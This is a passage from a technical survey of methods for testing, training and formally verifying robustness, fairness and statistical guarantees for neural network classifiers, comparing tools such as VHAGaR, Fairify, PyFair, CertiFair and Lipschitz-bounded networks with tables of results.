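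VHAGaR's lower bounds were on average 6.5 times Marabou's, 9.2 times those from sampling a data set and 25.6 times those from sampling random images. The table shows some results for a digit classifier with 550 neurons. All values except the times are percentages of the highest possible confidence, averaged over pairs of classes.

| Change to the image | Random images | Data set | VHAGaR lower bound | VHAGaR upper bound | VHAGaR's time (minutes) |
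|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel by up to 0.05 | 3.4 | 12 | 23 | 44 | 180 |
| Brightness up by as much as 0.25 | 1.1 | 6 | 29 | 31 | 94 |
| Black 9 × 9 square near the centre | 1.7 | 9 | 36 | 36 | 1.2 |
| Black 5 × 5 square in a corner | 0.4 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0.8 |
| Shift by 1 to 3 pixels in both directions | 2.5 | 19 | 93 | 93 | 3.8 |
| Rotation by 10° | 1.5 | 11 | 80 | 81 | 1.6 |

VHAGaR can also compute the confidence above which a perturbation cannot cause a particular misclassification. If this network classifies an image as a 5 with a confidence above 2, adding a black 5 × 5 square near the centre cannot change the classification to a 4. To rule out a change to a 0, the confidence has to be above 13. Confidence here is a difference between raw scores, not a percentage.

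### Why sampling makes a network look safer

Sampling estimates the same maximum as VHAGaR, but only from the images it tries. Suppose the bank has three customers, with incomes of 0.493, 0.524 and 0.60. An income change of 0.01 can make either of the first two lose the loan, but not the third. The first two decisions have confidences of 0.003 and 0.004, so a tester would conclude that decisions with a confidence above 0.004 are stable. But a new applicant with an income of 0.528 has a confidence of 0.008 and would lose the loan if the income fell to 0.518.

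More samples can only raise the estimate, so it approaches the true threshold from below. Because a lower threshold means a more robust network, any error makes the network look more robust than it is. For the black square near the centre, sampling the data set gives a threshold of 9%, but VHAGaR found an image, classified with about 36% confidence, whose class changes when the square is added.

The factor of 25.6 for random images is less informative than the factor of 9.2 because Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen followed an earlier method that averages over the samples instead of taking the maximum. An average would usually be far below the maximum even if the sampler had found the worst image. VHAGaR also took about 116 times as long as sampling. Samples can be used to estimate how often a property fails, and a later section covers methods that do this.

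### Does behaviour on meaningless images matter?

VHAGaR's guarantee covers every possible image, and most possible images are noise. A developer may object that it doesn't matter how a digit classifier classifies noise, and that noise can make a good network look fragile.

The results in the table partly support this objection. On average over the classes, the network's highest confidence for any image in the data set is 30% of the highest possible value. The thresholds for the central square, the shift and the rotation are all higher than that, so these guarantees typically cover none of the images in the data set. Unnatural images probably cause the high threshold for small shifts. For example, a pattern of stripes one pixel wide, unlike a picture of a digit, turns into its own negative when it moves by one pixel.

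Across all experiments, VHAGaR's upper bound averaged 0.9 times the highest confidence in the data set, or 0.69 times excluding shifts and rotations. Many guarantees therefore cover some real images, but only those the network classifies most confidently.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen reply that restricting the analysis to meaningful images would require a formal description of them, which generally doesn't exist, so they treat the set of all images as an over-approximation of the meaningful ones. This is a good defence of the upper bound, because if no image above the threshold can change class, then no meaningful image above it can either. It doesn't work for the lower bound, since the counterexample may be noise. For meaningful images, the true threshold lies between the data-set estimate and VHAGaR's upper bound (9% to 36% for the central square, 19% to 93% for shifts). For real digits,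 sampling may therefore be off by much less than a factor of 9.2, but there is no way to compute how much less.

The usual alternative is to verify neighbourhoods of chosen images. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) argues that designers want to know about all "relevant" neighbourhoods, and verifies the neighbourhoods of many given inputs together to save time. Fukuda and colleagues' SABRE proofs for images also cover only inputs close to a seed image. Such proofs avoid noise but do not cover images outside the chosen neighbourhoods.

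How much the objection matters depends on the inputs. Flinkow and colleagues point out that sensor readings, unlike pixels, have a definite physical meaning, so an engineer can state a sensible range for each one. The difficulty is worse for text than for images, because a small box around a sentence's numerical representation may contain no other sentence.

### Confidence as a probability

Athavale and colleagues developed a similar verifier in the same year, but they measure confidence as a probability. Most classifiers end with a function called softmax, which turns the scores z₁, …, zₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1. The probability of class i is

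1 / (1 + the sum of exp(zⱼ − zᵢ) over all other classes j).

Their verifier joins two copies of the network and passes the result to Marabou, which accepts only piecewise linear functions, so they have to approximate softmax. They replace the sum over all rivals with a bound based on the strongest one. If m is the gap between the winning score and the runner-up, which is VHAGaR's measure of confidence, then the probability lies between

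1 / (1 + (n − 1)exp(−m)) and 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

The upper value is exact if the other rivals have negligible scores, and the lower value is exact if all rivals are tied. The verifier uses the lower value and approximates the curve with 35 straight segments, each accurate to within 0.005. The largest possible error from ignoring the weaker rivals is (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)². This is 0 for two classes, about 0.17 for three and 0.5 for ten, which is why the method is recommended only for networks with two to five outputs.

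The verifier remains sound if the user allows for this error. To certify a three-class network at a confidence of 0.90, the user must prove the property at 0.73. A counterexample found at 0.73 may not be a counterexample at 0.90, so the user has to run the network on it and check the actual confidence.

The tested networks had up to 50 neurons. For a network trained on German credit data, a search over thresholds took 45 seconds and found that the network was robust above a confidence of 0.75. For three other networks, the reported proofs cover all confidences above 0.5 and took 50 seconds or less each.

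These results may be weaker than they sound. Two of the three other networks have only two classes, so the winning class always has a probability of at least 0.5. A threshold of exactly 0.5 therefore excludes almost nothing, and only a network whose decision ignores its continuous inputs could pass. Athavale and colleagues describe the credit network as robust "for all input distances" above 0.75. If that is literally true, and even one applicant has a confidence above 0.75, all other applicants must receive the same class. The network uses both classes, so no applicant could have such a confidence and the guarantee would cover nobody. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that a network with low confidence everywhere passes without being robust. A report of a threshold should therefore include the number of real inputs that exceed it.

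In 2026, Athavale and colleagues found that their original requirement could fail even for networks that seem secure. It forbids any change from a confident decision to a different one, even if the network is unsure about the second. Their newer verifier, TwoSafe, also offers a version of the requirement that applies only when the network is confident about both inputs. This version makes sense if a person reviews the unsure cases, but not if the system acts on them automatically. TwoSafe's tests included a classifier with 561 inputs that recognises human activities from wearable sensors. Athavale and colleagues describe earlier global verifiers as limited to tens of neurons, which overlooks VHAGaR's results on networks with up to 2,077.

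### What training adds, and for which inputs

A verifier can only measure the robustness that training has produced. Casadio and colleagues compared several ways of training for robustness, but all their requirements concern small neighbourhoods of given images, so their study is evidence about local robustness, not about a hyperproperty.

They compared data augmentation, adversarial training and training with a penalty for breaking a logical constraint. Data augmentation added two perturbed copies of every image, with the perturbations chosen at random or by a simple attack. Adversarial training used a stronger attack. They trained separate networks with penalties for three constraints. The first, a Lipschitz condition, limits the change in the output to a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The second, standard robustness, sets a fixed limit on the output change, and the third requires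 a probability of at least 0.52 for the correct class.

| Training | Accuracy: clothing, signs | Class proved stable: clothing, signs | Output change proved small: clothing, signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.2%, 92.4% | 1.5%, 0.5% | 0.5%, 0% |
| Random augmentation | 88.6%, 92.8% | – | – |
| Attack-based augmentation | 88.8%, 94.5% | – | – |
| Adversarial | 85.1%, 83.5% | – | – |
| Penalty: correct class above 0.52 | 88.1%, 91.9% | 2.0%, 1.0% | 1.0%, 0% |
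| Penalty: output change | 88.2%, 93.3% | 2.0%, 3.0% | 65.8%, 24.0% |
| Penalty: Lipschitz | 86.6%, 93.1% | 34.0%, 4.5% | 100%, 97.0% |

Marabou produced the proofs, using 200 test images per data set and smaller versions of the networks. It did not check any network trained with augmentation or adversarial training, so the evidence on those methods comes only from attacks. Against attacks, adversarial training did best on the two constraints other than the Lipschitz one, but it clearly reduced accuracy. Augmentation gave the best accuracy but, as noted in the first section, made small networks easier to attack. On an 18-layer network, augmentation improved robustness over ordinary training, though less than any other method did.

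The Lipschitz penalty looks far better than the rest, partly because it set a stricter target. With the chosen settings, it allowed the output to change by at most 1 at the edge of the neighbourhood, while the standard constraint allowed 10. A network that narrowly misses the stricter target can still meet the looser one. None of the networks, even those trained with the Lipschitz penalty, satisfied the Lipschitz condition on any image that Marabou checked. A small change in the scores can still alter the class, which is why only 34.0% and 4.5% of the images had a provably stable class.

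Flinkow and colleagues extended this approach to a much wider range of written properties in 2025. Their program turns a condition into a penalty. For example, "a is at most b" becomes max(0, a − b). During training, an attack searches the inputs the property covers for the worst violation, and the penalty pushes the network to correct it. For a digit classifier, the share of test images on which the property held under attack rose from 0.49% to 92.38%, while accuracy fell from 99.30% to 96.96%. A different translation into penalties achieved similar robustness but reduced accuracy to 86.27%.

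They also trained a controller for a gliding drone, which steers by moving its centre of mass. One property required the controller's output to stay moderate when the drone is close to its planned path and at a suitable angle. The ordinary controller violated this property under every attack, while the retrained one satisfied it under 95% of them. Retraining raised the typical error from 3% to 9% of the output range. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so the tests probably used only 64 inputs. Flinkow and colleagues say that such penalties give almost no formal guarantee.

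Certified training tries to close this gap by producing networks that a verifier can handle. Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a verifier proves robustness, alongside accuracy under attack. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, since an attack can miss a failure and a verifier can fail to find a proof. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) both train a network to imitate another that already resists attacks. The second paper reports gains as large as those of the best recent methods, with some extra computation. But for small colour photographs whose pixels may change by 8 levels out of 255, it calls networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound the "unquestioned state-of-the-art".

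### Networks with a built-in limit on change

A Lipschitz bound K says how fast an output can change between any two inputs:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

A Lipschitz bound K is a hyperproperty over the whole input space, and dividing a score difference by K gives a robustness certificate. Suppose the difference between the two highest scores is 0.6 and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance (K = 2). Then no input change smaller than 0.6/2 = 0.3 can reverse their order. With more than two classes, one repeats this for every rival class and keeps the smallest distance. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a certificate takes a single forward pass, the same as an ordinary prediction.

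The same inequality gives an upper bound on the threshold that VHAGaR computes. If changes are at most ε, every decision with a confidence above Kε is stable, even when the input is noise. For the credit-scoring function, K is 2 and ε is 0.01, so the bound is 0.02. The exact threshold is 0.01, so using the bound avoids the search but guarantees stability for fewer applicants. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) applies this idea, which comes from Leino and colleagues. Its program computes a bound for each pair of classes once and uses the stored bounds to certify any later output.

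Computing a useful K is the hard part. Multiplying the bounds of the individual layers gives a valid K, but it can be far too large. Ten layers that each at most double a distance give K = 1,024, even if the network never stretches any distance that much. Designers therefore build layers with a bound of 1, often from orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances exactly and so keep the product close to the true value. The guarantee then comes from the architecture, unlike with the Lipschitz penalty of Casadio and colleagues, and training only has to make the network accurate and its score differences large.

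Until recently, most of these Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters and gained little from becoming larger. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to between 1 and 2 billion. Its training method keeps the matrices orthogonal by taking small steps that preserve distances and occasionally correcting the accumulated error. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it improved on earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% in the share of images classified correctly with a proof that no change of up to 1 in Euclidean distance would alter the classification.

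Euclidean distance combines the changes to all pixels, whereas most of the verifiers above limit the largest change to any one pixel. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, proves that checking local robustness of ReLU networks is in co-NP when distance means the largest single change or the sum of all changes. The proof fails for Euclidean distance because the constraints are no longer linear. Lipschitz certificates avoid this problem because they don't require a search.

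Certified accuracy still depends heavily on the task and on how carefully the certificate is computed. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) compares four ways of calculating certificates for the same networks. On pictures of clothing, ordinary accuracy was 89.10%, and between 78% and 80% of the images were both correctly classified and certified against changes of up to 0.25, depending on the calculation. On small colour photographs, ordinary accuracy was 57.74%, and the share both correctly classified and certified against changes of up to 0.141 ranged from 17% to 36%. A change of 0.141 spread evenly over a photograph's 3,072 values alters each value by less than one brightness level.

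The paper mainly addresses the mismatch between mathematical proofs, which assume exact arithmetic, and computers, which round every result. Its certifier accounts for rounding and rejects a network if a layer has so many inputs that rounding errors could overwhelm the calculation. In 16-bit arithmetic, the relative error of one rounding can reach 1/2,048. The photograph classifier has 3,072 inputs, so the errors could add up to more than the result itself, and the certifier rejects it at that precision.

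## Individual fairness: generated test cases, fair training and proof

Robustness limits the effect of small input changes. Individual fairness names attributes, such as sex or race, that must not affect the decision however much they change. Researchers have tested this property, trained for it and tried to prove it on the same few public data sets, which makes the approaches easier to compare. Besides COMPAS, the main ones are:

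- Adult, also called Census: does a person earn more than $50,000 a year?
- German Credit: is a loan applicant a good risk?
- Bank Marketing: will a client open a term deposit?
- Law School: will a student pass the bar exam?

### Two versions of the property

The strict version, given in symbols in the first section, requires the same decision for any two people who differ only in protected attributes. Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, also verify a relaxed version, which covers similar people as well as identical ones:

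for all x, x′ in X, if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every unprotected attribute i, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

The protected attributes may take any values, and εᵢ is the largest difference in attribute i that still counts as similar. A proof of the relaxed version also proves the strict version, in which every εᵢ is 0.

The relaxed version is stricter than it seems, because the chain argument from the first section applies to it. If people whose working hours differ by at most one hour a week count as similar, only a network that ignores working hours can satisfy it over the whole domain. Dwork and colleagues' graded version avoids this problem because it limits differences between scores and allows small differences to add up.

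### How testers find unfair pairs

The simplest tester takes a real record, changes the protected attribute and compares the two decisions. Most newer testers search near the decision boundary, where changing the attribute is more likely to change the decision. According to the survey *Fairness Testing* (2022), one of them, ADF, first uses the network's gradients to move a record towards the boundary until it finds a discriminatory pair, then searches near that pair for more.

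*MAFT* (2024) does the same without access to the network's parameters, by estimating the gradients from the network's outputs. It starts from 1,000 records, then generates 1,000 variants of each unfair one it finds. It found about as many pairs as EIDIG, a faster successor to ADF that does use the parameters. These counts are useful for comparing testers, but they are a poor measure of how often a network is unfair, because the second phase is designed to collect pairs that lie close together.

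The generated people may also be unrealistic. *Latent Imitator* (2023) raises this objection against earlier testers and tries to meet it by generating more natural examples. Verifiers have the same problem. One of Biswas and Rajan's published counterexamples is a pair that includes an 89-year-old who works 59 hours a week. Such a pair refutes the property as written, but a developer may reasonably care more about pairs that resemble real applicants.

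### PyFair's search, path by path

Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, present PyFair, a tester that can sometimes finish with a proof. It uses self-composition: two copies of the network share the unprotected attributes, and each copy has its own protected ones. "Concolic" combines "concrete" and "symbolic", because the tool runs the network on actual numbers while recording the calculation as formulas. The search works like this:

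1. Run the paired network on one input and record whether each ReLU unit is active. Each result is a condition on the attributes, and together the conditions describe a path through the network.
2. Reverse one condition, keep the earlier ones, and ask a solver for an input that satisfies them all.
3. If the solver finds one, run the paired network on it. If the two copies disagree, report the pair. Otherwise, add the new path's conditions to the queue.
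4. If the solver proves that no such input exists, close that branch.
5. Continue until the queue is empty.

An empty queue proves that no discriminatory pair exists, provided that the formulas exactly describe the network's decision rule and the permitted inputs. If the search runs out of time first, such a pair may still exist.

Huang and colleagues first used the underlying tool, PyCT, which changes the protected attribute of one record at a time. With up to 1,500 starting records per network, it found discriminatory pairs in 23 of 25 networks. Four of these were Bank Marketing networks in which random testing had found no unfairness after 100 rounds of changing the client's age in 100 records.

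Fairify, Biswas and Rajan's verifier, had found pairs in 19 of the 25 networks. PyCT found pairs in five networks where Fairify found none, and found none in one network where Fairify did. However, some PyCT searches ran for hours, while Fairify had 30 minutes. With an hour and a finer division of the inputs, Fairify found pairs in three of those five networks.

When PyFair checked several protected attributes at once, it found violating pairs in 15 of 17 networks and proved none of the 17 fair. It missed a violation in one of the other two, a German Credit network. Fairify had already found a pair in that network that differed only in sex, and this pair also violates the property PyFair was checking, which covered age and sex.

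To see whether PyFair could complete a proof, Huang and colleagues took five German Credit networks and set all weights leading from the applicant's age to zero, so the weights alone show that age has no effect. PyFair proved this for the two smallest networks, taking 1,798 seconds for the one with 23 neurons and 40 seconds for the one with 24. It reached the 1,800-second limit on the other three, which had 64 to 138 neurons. The number of paths makes the proof difficult even when the reason for fairness is obvious.

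### Retraining on the pairs

ADF and EIDIG also use the pairs they find as training data. Both methods label a random 5% of the generated examples by majority vote, add them to the original data and retrain the network. On one Adult network, this reduced the share of sampled records whose decision changed with the protected attributes from 9.33% to 2.61% with ADF, and to 1.00% and 1.24% with two versions of EIDIG. PyFair still found a discriminatory pair in each retrained network. It took about four to seven hours, compared with eight and a half for the original network, so search time is a poor measure of fairness.

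*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compares several repairs on the same networks and also measures accuracy. The simplest repair fine-tunes the network on copies of records with the protected attribute changed and the label kept. GRFT finds discriminatory pairs and trains the network to give both members similar outputs. The paper's own method, ProF, combines training with a proof. The table gives averages over nine combinations of data set and protected attribute.

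| Repair | Unfair records among the 100 used for repair | Unfair records in the full data set | Unfair inputs among 100,000 random ones | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.22% | 10.56% | 4.79% | 79.1% |
| Changed copies | 3.56% | 4.13% | 1.90% | 77.3% |
| GRFT | 2.78% | 3.02% | 1.31% | 75.8% |
| ProF | 0% | 0.43% | 0.33% | 76.9% |

Some individual results were worse than the averages suggest. Training on changed copies raised the share of unfair records from 2.60% to 4.30% for gender in German Credit, and from 4.15% to 5.56% for race in Adult. After the German Credit repair, one tester found 5.79 times as many discriminatory pairs as before. GRFT reduced accuracy most for age in COMPAS, from 73.85% to 63.24%.

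For each of 100 training records, ProF computes an over-approximation of the last hidden layer's values for everyone who counts as similar to the person in the record, and trains the network to make this set smaller. A solver then finds the smallest change to the final layer that puts all outputs for each such group on the same side of the decision threshold. The solver step provides the guarantee, and the training makes a small change more likely to be enough.

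The labelling problem from earlier sections takes a different form here. The solver can assign either approval or refusal of the loan to a whole group, and it uses whichever combination changes the weights least. The resulting decisions are consistent, but nobody has judged whether they are right.

ProF's proof covers the 100 records and the people similar to them. The low rates elsewhere were measured rather than proved, and GRFT did better on one of them. For race in Adult, 0.64% of the records remained unfair after GRFT, compared with 1.48% after ProF.

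### Fairify: split the inputs, shrink the network

Biswas and Rajan wanted to settle the question for the whole domain. They first gave the joined copies to Z3, a general-purpose solver, with a limit of 30 hours per network. It settled one of 25. Fairify makes the problem smaller before it calls the solver:

1. Divide the domain into regions by cutting attributes with many values into ranges. With the main settings, this gives 510 regions for Bank Marketing, 201 for German Credit and 16,000 for Adult.
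2. In each region, compute limits on every neuron's input. If a neuron can never become active there, remove it. If the limits are inconclusive, ask the solver about that neuron alone.
3. Give the solver two copies of the smaller network and ask for a discriminatory pair, with a limit of 100 seconds.
4. If there is no answer, also remove neurons that stayed inactive in 1,000 simulated runs and whose values look similarly negligible, and try again.

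The removals in step 2 don't change any decision in the region, so a proof for the smaller network also holds for the original. Step 4 lacks this guarantee, because a neuron that was inactive in 1,000 runs may become active for another input. Biswas and Rajan solve this by deploying the reduced network that the solver checked. They measured no loss of accuracy from these removals.

Within 30 minutes, Fairify settled 19 of the 25 networks, all by finding a discriminatory pair. With smaller regions and an hour for each of the remaining six, it found pairs in three more. The last three remained undecided, and Fairify proved none of the 25 fair over the whole domain.

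The results for individual regions are more informative than the overall verdicts. One German Credit network was fair in 199 of 201 regions, while another was unfair in 195. Both count as unfair overall, but the first is much closer to being fair. For Adult, Fairify usually covered only a tiny part of the domain in 30 minutes. On one network, it reached 10 of 16,000 regions, found pairs in three and got no answer for seven.

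*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) improves on the fixed division. It computes output bounds for both protected groups in a region. If the bounds show that both groups always receive the same decision, the region is fair, and if they show that the groups always receive opposite decisions, it is unfair throughout. Otherwise, FairQuant splits the region and repeats the check on each part. It reports a lower limit on the percentage of inputs that are provably fair. It often finishes in seconds where Fairify times out after 30 minutes.

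A bank could use this to state, for example, that at least 80% of possible applicants are treated fairly. But the percentage gives every possible applicant equal weight, so the share of the bank's actual customers who are treated fairly could be much higher or lower.

### CertiFair: a fairness term, then a proof

Fairify unsurprisingly found mostly violations, because it checks networks that were not trained to be fair. In *CertiFair*, Khedr and Shoukry (2022) add a fairness term to the training and then verify two joined copies of the network, which they call a product network. Their verifier is sound and complete. They divide the domain into one region for each combination of categories, such as occupation and marital status, and count the regions with no counterexample.

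They compare two fairness terms. The local one penalises the worst loss among people similar to each training example. The global one penalises an upper bound on how far apart the outputs for two inputs in the domain can be, and doesn't depend on the data. The table shows the results for the strict version of fairness, on networks with two hidden layers of 20 or 30 neurons.

| Data set | Accuracy: ordinary, global term, local term | Regions proved fair: ordinary, global term, local term |
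|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.6%, 82.3%, 83.3% | 1.8%, 97.9%, 95.3% |
| German Credit | 75.3%, 72.7%, 69.7% | 14.8%, 92.6%, 82.7% |
| COMPAS | 68.3%, 65.1%, 63.8% | 47.2%, 100%, 100% |
| Law School | 87.6%, 84.9%, 86.7% | 34.2%, 70.1%, 86.5% |

Training with the global term therefore greatly increased provable fairness and lowered accuracy by two to three points, although only the COMPAS networks were proved fair everywhere. Because the verifier is complete, each region without a proof contains a discriminatory pair unless the verifier ran out of time.

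Khedr and Shoukry also prove that a network is fair if the global term reaches zero. However, their bound covers all pairs of inputs, including people who have nothing in common, so it is zero only if every input receives the same score. No useful network can meet this condition. In practice, the term makes fair networks more likely, but a verifier is still needed to prove that they are fair. Too much weight on the term reduces accuracy. In German Credit, with the relaxed version, the share of regions proved fair rose from 95% to 100% when they increased the weight fivefold, but accuracy fell from 73% to 66%.

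The relaxed version lets numerical attributes differ slightly, and all regions of Adult were reported to be provably fair, with an accuracy of 82.34%. The chain argument implies more than the paper discusses. If numerical attributes can take any value within a region, everyone in that region must get the same decision, whatever their age, working hours or capital gains. The network can then use only the categories. That may be acceptable, but a bank should know that it is giving up all numerical information to get this fairness.

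### Does fairness survive training?

In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) propose starting with a fair network and changing it only in ways that keep it fair, so that no final proof is needed.

Zhang and Sun first create a network with tiny random weights and give it to Fairify, which proved such networks fair on all six data sets in 2.3 to 38.1 minutes. These untrained networks are easy to verify because their inputs barely affect their output. For an ordinary Adult network, Biswas and Rajan's results show that Fairify proved 15 regions fair, taking an average of 178 seconds per region. Zhang and Sun cite this result as a contrast but misreport it as 15 regions "falsified" in 178 minutes.

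The second part is the training. Each time the program feeds a record to the network, it keeps the true protected attribute with probability p and otherwise replaces it with another value. This technique, randomised response, comes from surveys on sensitive questions. Zhang and Sun choose p before training so that the protected attribute's effects on the expected weight updates cancel out.

For an attribute with two values, coded as s = −1 and s = +1, we can work out what p must be. Let w be the weight that carries s into a hidden unit. The derivative of the unit's input with respect to w is s, so its expected value under randomised response is

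ps − (1 − p)s = (2p − 1)s.

This is zero only if p = ½. The program therefore replaces the attribute with a coin flip, and the network learns from records whose stated sex is unrelated to the person's real sex. This is in effect data augmentation, because over time each record appears with both values and the same label.

The claim that a fair network stays fair depends on an argument about a single update. Let g be the difference between the network's outputs for two people who differ only in the protected attribute. If g is 0 before the update, and the gradient is the same for both people or cancels out across the attribute's values, then g is still 0 afterwards. Zhang and Sun apply this to every step and conclude that the final network is fair for all inputs, with no need to verify it. The argument has several gaps:

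- Fairify proves that the two people receive the same class, whereas the argument needs their outputs to be exactly equal. Two outputs of 0.002 and 0.003 give the same class, but g is not 0.
- The proof uses a linear approximation that is accurate for small updates. Each step can leave a small error, and training involves tens of thousands of steps.
- The cancellation holds on average. In a batch of 64 records, 64 coin flips split evenly only about 10% of the time, and any other split can give the attribute a small influence. Zhang and Sun bound the probability of large deviations, which is weaker than ruling them out.
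- They solve for p using the gradients of the initial network, which change during training.

With a continuous attribute such as income, even a tiny influence of the protected attribute can matter, because it shifts the decision threshold slightly for one group and someone's income may lie between the two groups' thresholds. The argument therefore makes it plausible that violations are rare but doesn't prove that the final network has none. It would be exact if the weights on the protected attribute started at 0 and every record appeared equally often with both values, because the updates to those weights would then cancel completely and they would stay at 0. But the network would then ignore the protected attribute, and deleting it would have the same effect.

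The measured results are good. Zhang and Sun changed the protected attribute of every record in the test data and counted how often the decision stayed the same. Their networks scored 100% in all nine comparisons. Ordinary training did much worse on some data sets:

| Data set and attribute | Decisions unchanged, ordinary training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, fair training |
|---|---|---|---|
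| Census, age | 96.80% | 83.30% | 83.23% |
| German Credit, age | 88.50% | 75.50% | 75.50% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 84.19% | 89.00% | 88.51% |
| COMPAS, race | 90.11% | 72.53% | 67.75% |
| Health insurance claims, gender | 64.10% | 80.70% | 80.70% |
| Law School, gender | 25.60% | 84.41% | 84.40% |

On the Law School data, the ordinary network changed its decision for about three-quarters of the students when their gender changed. Fair training barely reduced accuracy there, so the ordinary network had been relying heavily on an attribute that added little to its accuracy. Accuracy fell substantially only on COMPAS, by nearly five points. Fair training on the Census data took about 2% longer than ordinary training.

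The German Credit result is somewhat suspect. The untrained network was already 75.55% accurate, so fair training added nothing. A network that gives every applicant the same answer would also score 100% on this fairness test. Khedr and Shoukry report the share of positive decisions to rule this out, and Zhang and Sun's comparison would be more convincing if it included that figure.

Ma and colleagues' results show that changed copies alone don't reliably remove unfairness from a network that already has it. Zhang and Sun probably do better because their networks start with almost no dependence on the protected attribute and nothing in their training encourages it. A developer would still have to verify the trained network to turn Zhang and Sun's measurements into a guarantee.

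### Correlated features

A much simpler way to guarantee the strict version is to leave out the protected attribute. The bank can do this without changing an existing network by entering the same value for sex for every applicant. Two people who differ only in sex then produce identical inputs and must receive identical decisions. This needs no solver and works for a network of any size, although it may reduce accuracy.

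A system can satisfy this property and still discriminate. Khedr and Shoukry warn that removing sensitive attributes doesn't remove discrimination, because other features can reveal those attributes. They point to systems in housing, criminal justice and education that have discriminated without using sensitive attributes explicitly. The same objection applies to every strict proof and test in this section. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with an income of at least 0.50, and 60% of men but only 40% of women earn that much. Changing an applicant's sex never changes the decision, so the property holds for every possible applicant, but women still receive fewer loans.

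One reply is to widen the definition of similar people. For example, Biswas and Rajan check whether a network trained on the Adult dataset is fair with respect to race when people count as similar whatever their marital status. This check can detect a network that uses marital status as a proxy for race. *Fairness Testing* describes a tester, SBFT, that changes protected and unprotected attributes together for a related reason. The drawback of the wider definition is that the network can no longer use the proxy at all, even where it carries legitimate information. Someone also has to decide which features are proxies, because a verifier can't.

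A second reply uses causal reasoning. Kim and colleagues describe the strict version as a "non-probabilistic form of counterfactual fairness". The full form compares the decision with the one the person would have received if born with a different sex, so it also changes features that sex would have influenced, such as occupation or income. This addresses the objection directly, but it requires a causal model of how these features arise, and the strength of the guarantee depends on how accurate that model is.

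Comparing the groups' average approval rates would reveal the gap in the lending example. But as the first section explained, no fixed number of runs can show that a requirement on these averages is violated, so the two-copy methods don't apply. Khedr and Shoukry leave open how their training affects such group measures.

Historical discrimination can also enter through the training labels. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, change a few labels that may be biased, retrain the network and check whether one person's prediction changes. They can apply this to people whose prediction passes the strict test. A changed prediction shows that the decision depended on those labels, though not that the labels were wrong. Tests and proofs of a trained network cannot detect this dependence because they do not examine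 the training data.

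## Statistical guarantees from sampled tests, including for language models

A verifier can run for hours on a network with a few thousand units and still return no answer. A developer without a proof can instead test the network on randomly drawn inputs and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate, called a statistical certificate. Unlike a proof, the certificate does not rule out all failures. But it requires only the network's outputs, so researchers can compute one even for a language model whose parameters they cannot access.

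### What 1,000 passed tests guarantee

Suppose a network violates a hyperproperty on a share p of all pairs of inputs. If a tester draws N pairs independently, each passes with probability 1 − p, so the probability that they all pass is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ e^(−pN).

For p = 3/N, the right-hand side is e⁻³, just under 5%. A network that fails on at least 3/N of the pairs therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing every test. If it passes them all, the tester can state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/N.

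The credit-scoring function f from the first section has a 41% chance of passing 1,000 random pairs. If it does, the upper bound on its violation rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The true rate is 0.09%, so the certificate is correct even though f is not monotone. To certify a rate below 0.09%, the tester would need about 3,300 passes in a row, and f has only a 5% chance of passing that many.

When some tests fail, testers often use the Clopper-Pearson method to calculate lower and upper limits on the failure rate. With 5 failures in 50 tests, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.3% to 21.8%.

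*Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) uses a test equivalent to the 3/N bound, which can miss rare violations. One of its examples is a bus that carries data between the components of an electronic device. The property requires that the address to which the controller sends data not affect the signal on the data line. An exact model checker found a violation. The paper's sampler, SVHyper, drew 90,000 samples, found no violation and accepted the property with a tolerance of 5%. The two results are consistent because SVHyper's acceptance means only that violations are rarer than the tolerance.

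A 5% bound on the share of violating pairs would have needed only 59 independent pairs. SVHyper needed many more samples because it compares each of many runs with hundreds of others. This supports the stronger claim that few runs violate the property with more than a small share of other runs.

### When the inputs change

The failure rate depends on both the network and the input distribution. Suppose the bank opens a branch where every applicant's income lies between 0.48 and 0.53 on the scale from 0 to 1. All of f's failing pairs lie in this range, so f now violates monotonicity on 36% of random pairs of applicants. The certificate for 0.3% was correct, but it applied to applicants drawn from the whole range.

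A certificate can still give a useful bound after a mild shift in the distribution of pairs. If no pair becomes more than k times as likely, the failure rate can grow by at most a factor of k. A shift that at most doubles the probability of any pair would therefore raise the bound from 0.3% to 0.6%. At the new branch, pairs in the narrow range become 400 times as likely, which raises the bound to 120%, and a bound above 100% guarantees nothing.

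The failure rate also depends on how the tester forms the pairs. If the second income is always 0.01 above the first, instead of drawn independently, f fails on about 1.3% of pairs, which is 15 times the original rate for the same network and property.

An adversary doesn't draw inputs at random. Someone who knows about the dip can submit incomes of 0.50 and 0.51 every time, and every such pair fails. A bound on the failure rate limits the damage from an adversary only if the adversary can't find the failures or can't choose the inputs.

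### Why old tests cannot certify a retrained network

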